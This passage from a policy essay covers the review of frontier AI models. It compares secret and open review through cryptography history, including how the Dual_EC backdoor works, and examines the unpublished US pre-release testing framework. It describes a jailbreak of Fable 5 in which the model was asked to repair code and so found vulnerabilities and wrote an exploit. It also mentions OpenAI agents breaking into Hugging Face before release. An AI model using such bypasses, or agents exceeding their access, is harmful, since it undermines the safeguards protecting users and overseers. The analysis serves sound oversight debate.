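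Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The four tests don't cover this problem. He is right that METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal power to keep looking after Anthropic asks it to leave. But his conclusion is too strong, since METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public and could report losing access.

### Federally funded research centres

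Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do technical work for a government sponsor, usually under long contracts. The Federation names MITRE's national security centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

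The centres have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, so they could examine evidence that a university group could not. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would help in choosing operators.

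Adding an assessor takes time and money. The federation considers this manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist, but it may be underestimating the time. A 10-day assessment would take a third of the government's 30 days with a model. The centres would also have to compete with AI companies for qualified staff.

Funding is a further problem. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would appoint the centres and already sponsors the ones on the list. The centres would be independent of the developers, but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The SKIPJACK review shows the risk. The panel met at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Brickell's employer, Sandia, is a federally funded centre. Both institutions had the expertise and the clearances, but the panel still relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own work. A centre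 with a different main sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, would have a stronger claim to independence.

### American testers first

National secrecy rules can exclude qualified reviewers because of their nationality. SKIPJACK's classification barred its release to foreign nationals, so a British or Israeli cryptographer could not have joined the panel. AI testing has been more open, and American developers have given UK AISI early access to several models. But in September 2026, the US government reportedly asked developers to submit models to American testers before sending them to UK AISI.

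Reasonable arguments support this order. If a model has a dangerous ability, fewer people will have seen it before American officials can assess the risk. CAISI can also draw on classified information that it may be unable to share even with a close ally. A developer that fixes its model after the American tests can also send Britain a better version.

If American testers get a model first, UK AISI has less time to test it and may not be able to give a second opinion before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch and American testers keep it for 30. UK AISI then has 15 days, unless the developer postpones the release. UK AISI needed four rounds of testing for ChatGPT Agent, and a late start could leave time for only one. If the American results stay secret, British testers may also waste some of their 15 days rediscovering the same flaws.

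Simultaneous testing would avoid most of this delay but would expose the model to more people at once. Alternatively, the American priority could apply only to finished models, so that UK AISI could continue attacking prototype safeguards months earlier, as it did with OpenAI. British hospitals and banks will use many of these products, so Britain has good reason to want its own testers involved before the launch date is fixed.

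## Secret review and open review

The US government has asked to test AI models before Britain does, a request that assumes fewer people should know what a model can do. Cryptographers have argued over similar assumptions since the 1970s, and governments have reviewed ciphers both in secret and in public.

1. Publishing a test or a finding helps attackers more than defenders.
2. Only intelligence agencies know what real attackers can do, and they can't explain it in public.

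The case for openness also has two.

1. More reviewers find more weaknesses.
2. Outsiders can check whether the reviewer was competent and honest.

All of these can be true at once, so the question is how much each one matters in a given case. Suppose every reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. A panel of five has a 23% chance of finding it, and a crowd of 100 has a 99% chance. In practice the crowd does worse, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things, and some of the crowd may be attackers.

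### DES and its key

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. IBM offered one, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Critics suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that scramble data inside the cipher. They also thought the 56-bit key was short enough for the agency to break.

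They were wrong about the S-boxes. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the method the SKIPJACK panel later used in its tests, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, because the method would work against many other ciphers. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, but Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, insisted that IBM had designed the cipher alone.

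The critics were right about the key's length. According to the same history, the NSA wanted 48 bits, IBM started from 64, and they compromised on 56. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. At its rate of about 90 billion keys a second, trying every possible key would have taken about nine days for 56 bits, less than an hour for 48 bits, and more than six years for 64 bits.

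DES is the best evidence for the second premise of secrecy, since the NSA knew of an attack that no academic had described, and that knowledge made the cipher stronger. But the agency also used its position to weaken the key. Although outsiders could judge the key length, they had no way to tell whether the agency's advice on the S-boxes was equally self-interested. Keeping the attack secret also meant that designers who had never heard of it went on producing ciphers that it could break, such as FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT published in 1987.

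### Sending papers to the NSA first

By the late 1970s university researchers were publishing their own ciphers. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned that some of this work could harm national security, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly put a secrecy order on his cipher device in 1978.

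The NSA could seldom explain an objection to a paper without revealing the secret it wanted to protect, so authors had to obey or ignore its requests without being told the reasons. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, describing two new ciphers called Khufu and Khafre. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had read the paper gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Within about two years, Biham and Shamir had published an attack on a 16-round version of Khafre. If the paper had stayed private, they could not have warned people who were considering using the cipher.

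The scheme also applied only in the United States, while cryptography research went on in other countries too. Biham and Shamir did their work on differential cryptanalysis in Israel, where the NSA had no say. IBM and the agency had kept the technique secret for about 16 years, but they could not control when the secret ended.

### Dual_EC

In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating the random numbers that computers use to make cryptographic keys. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC. It uses a secret number, s, and two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical set whose points can be added together.

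1. It computes sQ (Q added to itself s times), takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new s.

Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. Every later output follows from it, including the keys. Working out d from P and Q alone is practically impossible, but whoever chose the two points could have started from d.

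Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, without accusing anybody. NIST left the generator in its recommendations. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and dropped it in 2014. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA has d. But in 2012 somebody broke into the code of Juniper Networks' firewalls, which used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q, and swapped in a different Q. Juniper found out in 2015. A hidden opening is therefore a risk even to people who trust the agency that designed it.

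Because the specification was public, two outsiders were able to find the problem about a year after NIST published it, but the generator stayed in use for another six years. NIST had never told the outsiders how the NSA picked Q. Designers usually address the suspicion that their constants were rigged by deriving them from something they couldn't have manipulated, such as the digits of pi, and showing the derivation.

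In 2014 an outside committee that included Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, reviewed NIST's conduct. It concluded that NIST should be able to consult the NSA but needed enough expertise of its own to reject the agency's advice.

### Contests for new standards

NIST had already tried open review when choosing the replacement for DES. It published its requirements and invited entries from anywhere in the world. Each team had to submit a full specification, the reasoning behind it and working code. NIST posted all of this, and the teams spent the next few years attacking one another's designs and presenting the results at public conferences.

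| Contest | Call for entries | Accepted entries | Later rounds | Winners | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (cipher) | 1997 | 15 | 5 in 1999 | Rijndael, 2000 | 2001 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2007 | 51 of 64 | 14 in 2009, 5 in 2010 | Keccak, 2012 | 2015 |
| Quantum-resistant schemes | 2016 | 69 of 82 | 26 in 2019, 15 in 2020 | Four in 2022, a fifth in 2025 | First three in 2024 |

(Quantum-resistant schemes are meant to stay secure even if somebody builds a large quantum computer, which could break most of the public-key cryptography in use.)

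Cryptographers often broke weak entries quickly. At the first AES conference, other cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's cipher, almost as soon as its designers had presented it. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner, Rijndael. A classified American review would have had to exclude them. The NSA also gave NIST technical help during the contest, and in 2003 it approved AES for classified information.

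Public attention also constrained NIST. In 2013, after Keccak had won, NIST proposed lowering some of Keccak's security settings to make it faster. The Snowden leaks that year had made people suspicious. Cryptographers objected, and NIST went back to settings close to the original ones. NIST may have had no sinister motive, but in a closed process outsiders would not have known to question the proposal.

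The contests are too slow for an AI company that plans to launch a product within months. AES took nearly five years from announcement to standard, and SHA-3 took almost eight.

### How Rainbow and SIKE fell

Two entries in the quantum-resistant contest were broken in 2022 after surviving for years. One was Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005 that had reached the final round. Its public key is a long list of quadratic equations with many unknowns. A forger has to solve these equations, which is normally infeasible, but the real signer knows a hidden structure that makes them easy to solve. Ward Beullens, then at IBM in Zurich, noticed that a random guess matches part of that structure about one time in 16. When it does, many of the unknowns drop out, and a computer can solve for the rest. For the smallest parameter set in Rainbow's second-round entry, he could recover a secret key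 on a laptop in an average of 53 hours.

In SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key, the secret is a path through an enormous network of elliptic curves. Nobody knows a quick way to find the path from its two ends alone. But SIKE's users also had to reveal where the path sends certain points to arrive at the same key.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used those extra points, along with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, to test guesses about the path one step at a time. If a path has 200 steps with two choices at each, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible paths, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs at most 400 checks. The attack broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced the scheme to a fourth round 25 days earlier.

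The idea behind SIKE was 11 years old by then, and Rainbow was 17. Their survival had reassured people more than it should have. Cryptographers had suspected since at least 2017 that SIKE's extra points might be dangerous, but few of them knew the branch of geometry in which Kani worked. Reviewers with similar backgrounds provide less scrutiny than their number suggests. Even so, NIST had made neither scheme a standard, and the designers had published everything that Beullens, Castryck and Decru needed for their attacks. A secret panel could have lacked the same knowledge, and the people who had it would never have seen the design.

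### AI joins the cryptanalysts

In 2026 AI became a serious reviewer of cryptographic schemes. HAWK, a signature scheme from a team that included researchers from Leiden University, had survived two rounds of expert review in a later NIST contest. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if anybody could find it efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a usable one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

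The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the key of a small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as big to be as secure as the designers had intended, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the contest the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

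Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack poses no practical threat because it still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. But it showed that checking results will be the next bottleneck, since the model developed the idea in about a week and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because they could run it.

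The same tools speed up design. The workshop talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes using AI to write code for three new schemes in one to two weeks each, work that used to take months. More schemes will therefore need reviewers. The older kind of open review was still going on in a NIST discussion group in May 2026. In *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*, Feussner and Semaev invited people there to attack their design and set a weakened version as a challenge. An outsider, Kevin Pucci, replied that he believed he had found an attack.

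Anthropic and three universities have also released *CryptanalysisBench*, a collection of ciphers on which anyone can test a model. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that recommends it for stress-testing new schemes before deployment. Designers could now run such a test before they submit an entry, which would move some of the review earlier.

AI weakens the case for keeping a finding secret because it shortens the time before someone else finds it. The NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to itself for more than a decade. A weakness that a model can find in 60 hours is unlikely to stay hidden once several developers have comparable models. But publishing could do much more damage if the weakness were in a cipher already in use. A bank can't replace its encryption overnight, and patching one program wouldn't fix a flaw in the cipher's mathematics.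 Anthropic says researchers, governments and industry still need to work out what to do in that case.

### Could an AI model go through an open contest?

Several conditions helped the cipher contests work. Every team attacked the same fixed specification. A break had an exact meaning, and other people could reproduce it. Breaking a well-known scheme earned a cryptographer recognition, and Castryck and Decru's attack also solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Publishing a cipher was also harmless, because somebody who downloads HAWK's specification gains no power to hurt anyone, and hardly anybody depends on a scheme while it is only a candidate.

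An unreleased AI model meets few of these conditions. The developer may change its weights every few weeks, as happened with the two builds of Mythos Preview. No specification states what the model should do in every situation, so people can disagree about whether an answer is a failure. When red-teamers reported harmful answers from ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI decided that its policy allowed some of them.

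Prestige is a weaker incentive too, because a jailbreak that the developer patches within a week makes a poor academic paper. Cash prizes can partly make up for that. Outsiders also can't repeat a test on a model they aren't allowed to use.

The decisive difference between models and ciphers is the harm that publication can do. For every researcher to be able to examine a model as thoroughly as cryptographers examined SIKE, the developer would have to publish the weights. If the model is good at breaking into networks, attackers would benefit immediately. The first premise of the argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for a dangerous model than it was for a candidate cipher.

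Some parts of the system could be reviewed openly. A developer could publish the design of a filter, attach it to an older model that is already public, and invite anyone to attack it. This would expose basic mistakes at little expense, although the results would not carry over completely, because a filter that works with one model may fail with another. The software that contains a model during tests could also go through open review, as could the rules under which a government examines models. Publishing those rules would give attackers no new ability unless the rules described particular defences in detail.

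### The unpublished American framework

The US government, by contrast, chose not to publish its framework for officials' early access to AI models. The June 2026 order called for this voluntary framework in addition to the classified cyber test. The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the test and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the order does not require anyone to publish the framework.

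Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. The public knows about its contents from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration review a model for up to 30 days. During the review, the developer is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

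They also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to the final product, but it loses much of the benefit of early review.

The administration has given few reasons for its secrecy. One official told Axios that the White House had no duty to share a document widely just because it was unclassified. Others have cited national security and ongoing changes to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. For example, officials told companies that the administration might extend the framework to open models.

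National security is a good reason to hide the test questions and a fairly good one to hide exactly where a model's weights are stored. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing the definition of "covered frontier model". The possibility of change is a weak reason for secrecy, because NIST often publishes drafts for comment and marks them as drafts.

Developers that officials have not briefed can't tell whether the framework covers the models they are building. People in the industry told Semafor that these developers may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. If so, secrecy reduces the number of models the government sees, which defeats the purpose of a voluntary scheme. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies that publish their models' weights also worry that customers may come to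 prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. These companies don't know whether they could apply for the same treatment.

Even the companies inside the process have to rely partly on memory because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), officials at the August meeting didn't let them scan or photograph the final text. One person familiar with the process summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final text also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents a model causes before release, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

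Critics in Washington come from both sides of politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, argues that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public from them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally wants lighter regulation, says the arrangement is effectively a licensing regime. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that outsiders can't judge whether the government's tests are any good. This is the main loss, because if the NSA's cyber test has a blind spot like the one that hid the attack on SIKE, the people most likely to notice it don't know what the test contains.

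### The lawsuit

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four government bodies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since officials had acknowledged it and shown it to private companies. It also argues that delay would make the records useless, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

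The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

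The main answer came on 30 October in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. The office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
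| Framework text, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and privileges for internal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileges for internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A list of trusted partners would show spies which companies had early access to a powerful model, and the office says it drew the names from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Neither point applies to the criteria for choosing partners.

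The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's implication in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or only a few passages may be sensitive. The law requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but the office says that none of the 60 pages contains such a part.

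The only record the office identified on legal authority was the draft order from May, nine days before the president signed the final version. The office listed no record that sets out the terms for companies that join Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November, so the refusal reflects the government's own view of what it may withhold.

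### CAISI's public reports

CAISI had been publishing some of its assessments, which gave outsiders a little to check. On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Ramkumar's article, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government. A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed its web page on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

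Some objections came from the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, Republican Senator Ted Budd argues that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

CAISI continued to publish some of its work. NIST's news page lists later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint exercise with UK AISI. Both Z.ai models have public weights, so anybody can repeat the tests, and CAISI reveals little by describing them. Outsiders most need reports on unreleased American models, which they cannot check themselves. If CAISI publishes only on foreign models, readers will also wonder whether it is reporting weaknesses or promoting American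 products.

### Publishing part of a review

Officials can publish some details of a technology and keep others secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is easier to keep secret than a whole system because it is shorter and easier to replace.

A test of AI models can follow the same rule. The agency publishes its method (what the test measures, how much computing time the model gets, how graders score it) and keeps the individual questions secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, takes roughly this position. He told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Keeping the questions secret also prevents a developer from training its model on the answers, even by accident. CAISI already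 does some of this work. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

Secret questions may not match the published method. An agency can guard against this by retiring some of them each year and letting outsiders examine a random sample. If the outsiders draw 50 questions at random from a large set of retired ones and find nothing wrong, then by the 3/n rule they can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the set is bad. The outsiders have to draw the sample themselves, because the agency could otherwise pick its best 50. The agency could also publish a hash of each question before the test, as Anthropic does with unpatched flaws, so that it can later prove it didn't rewrite any.

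Delayed publication suits findings better than rules. HAWK's designers had about a month's notice, which was enough because hardly anyone used the scheme. Flaws in working products take time to patch. The end date should be announced in advance, because officials will otherwise find reasons to extend the delay. Coppersmith explained the S-boxes 20 years after his team designed them, and four years after Biham and Shamir had made the secrecy pointless. For an AI model, a sensible date for publication might be a fixed number of months after release, or once a model with public weights reaches the same ability. By then attackers could learn little from the finding that they couldn't discover for themselves.

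Some material should stay secret for longer, such as the NSA's knowledge of how a hostile state breaks into power stations. A panel of outsiders with security clearances can examine it and report a conclusion, as the SKIPJACK reviewers did. This lets the agency contribute what it knows without making it public, and gives the public a partial check on the agency's honesty. The check is weaker than an open contest because five reviewers can miss things that hundreds would see, and readers have to trust the five. Soon after the NSA declassified SKIPJACK in 1998, outside cryptographers published an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. The attack did not break the full cipher, but it showed that the security margin was much smaller than outsiders had known.

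Officials found with the H5N1 papers that choosing whom to clear is also difficult. It would be harder still for a seven-page framework that concerns every AI developer, because many more people would want to read it. A panel would be more useful for the classified cyber test. Its members could report whether the questions measure what the NSA believes they measure, and could say publicly if the agency refused to show them something. METR and Transluce already have the right to disclose such refusals by AI companies.

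## Who may act on a finding

METR and Transluce can tell the public that a company refused to show them something, but they can't stop the company from releasing a model. The testers of American weapons were in much the same position, and some of the flaws they reported went unrepaired. A finding matters only if somebody uses one of four powers to act on it.

1. To advise: telling the developer or the public what is wrong and recommending a remedy.
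2. To delay: holding up a release for a limited time.
3. To attach conditions: allowing a release only if the developer changes something or accepts a limit.
4. To forbid: stopping a release, or reversing one, for as long as officials think necessary.

The American biosecurity board could only advise journals about the H5N1 papers. The White House delayed some virus research by pausing funding in 2014, and NIH attached a condition to the bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. The Dutch government could have forbidden Ron Fouchier to send his paper abroad by refusing him an export licence.

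A developer who knows that an official can forbid a release will usually accept conditions, and may treat the official's advice as an order. Advice without that power behind it can be ignored for years. The board that oversaw the Huawei centre could only publish its opinion, and British networks went on buying Huawei's equipment. In July 2020 ministers told the networks to remove it from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a new American sanction that cut Huawei off from the chips it had been using, not another bad report from the centre. Parliament did not give ministers a clear legal power to order such a removal until 2021.

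### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gives officials very little power beyond advising. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is under development. The developer can then give the government access to the model, on terms that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.

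The government's 30 days with a model come before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", though summaries of the order often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March and uses all the time allowed. Officials have it in March, banks and power companies get it in April, and the public gets it in May. Officials have two months' notice of the public release, but the defenders who most need the model wait a month for it. If the 30 days ran up to public release instead, officials and defenders could use the model together in April.

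Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as authority to block a release. They keep their powers under other laws, and they used such powers on Anthropic ten days later.

President Biden's October 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service sees three ways the voluntary replacement could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. It also notes that companies that volunteer may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, which gives them some reason not to. Even the NSA director's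 designation depends on cooperation, because officials can't run their classified test on an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The framework for early access was not due until August, but FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said officials had warned Anthropic to expect this release to be the order's first test case.

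Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a *Financial Times* report reprinted in The Irish Times. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on Friday 12 June.

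Officials called Anthropic the same day. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

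Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

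The department attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it created no approval requirement.

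### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A senior official told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The official said Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls, because the company did not take requests to fix the problem seriously.

Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything and describes a much smaller flaw. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair any flaws. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit.

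That comparison is good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was harmless, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done on a harder target, since weak models can do easy tasks too. Outsiders can't settle that question without Amazon's report or the government's own tests. Still, the remedy fits Anthropic's account better, because a filter aimed at one technique would have been an odd reason to lift the controls if the bypass had given access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, although it is reporting a regulator's opinion of its own product.

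The two sides even disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was hard to reach that Friday. The official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. An agreed procedure for emergencies would make this small dispute unnecessary.

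### The legal questions

The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly often to American firms that sell chips to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

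The connection between a chatbot that finds software bugs and weapons of mass destruction isn't obvious, and without the letter outsiders can't check how officials made it. It is also unclear whether using a model on Anthropic's computers counts as receiving an export, because the model never leaves them. Export law does count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this could apply to a company whose foreign employees use a model indirectly, through office software that sends requests to it. The law firm knows of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

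The letter did not apply to OpenAI's models, though they could reportedly do similar things. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in litigation over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply-chain risk. Administration officials said the June controls had nothing to do with that dispute, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then linked the two in a post on X, which made the denial harder to believe. A court might never have examined the question, because the 2018 law exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies.

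Export controls were also a poor fit for the stated problem. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that the controls kept foreign governments from using the models when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The letter did not restrict American criminals, who lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

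### What earlier vetting might have changed

Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. People close to the matter told the *Financial Times* that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested the model and cleared it days before release. More testing of this kind would probably still have missed some narrow jailbreak.

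A longer period with trusted partners might have caught this bypass. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, and its researchers found the bypass within three days of the public release. The repair took less than three weeks, so if they had received Fable 5 with its filters a month earlier, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before launch. The public would have had to wait for the product but would not have lost access to it after release.

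It would have helped more to agree in advance on how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone withdraws a model. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily somebody could discover it.

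Amazon's technique would score very differently on these. If Anthropic is right, the technique added almost nothing to what other models could do and helped with only a few tasks. But anyone could have found it, and it took little skill. Suppose it scores 1, 1, 5 and 5 out of 5. Adding the scores gives 12 out of 20, which sounds fairly serious, while multiplying them gives 25 out of 625, which sounds trivial. Multiplying seems to reflect the danger better, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is. Officials who saw mainly how easy the technique was and engineers who saw mainly how little it added could have disagreed in good faith.

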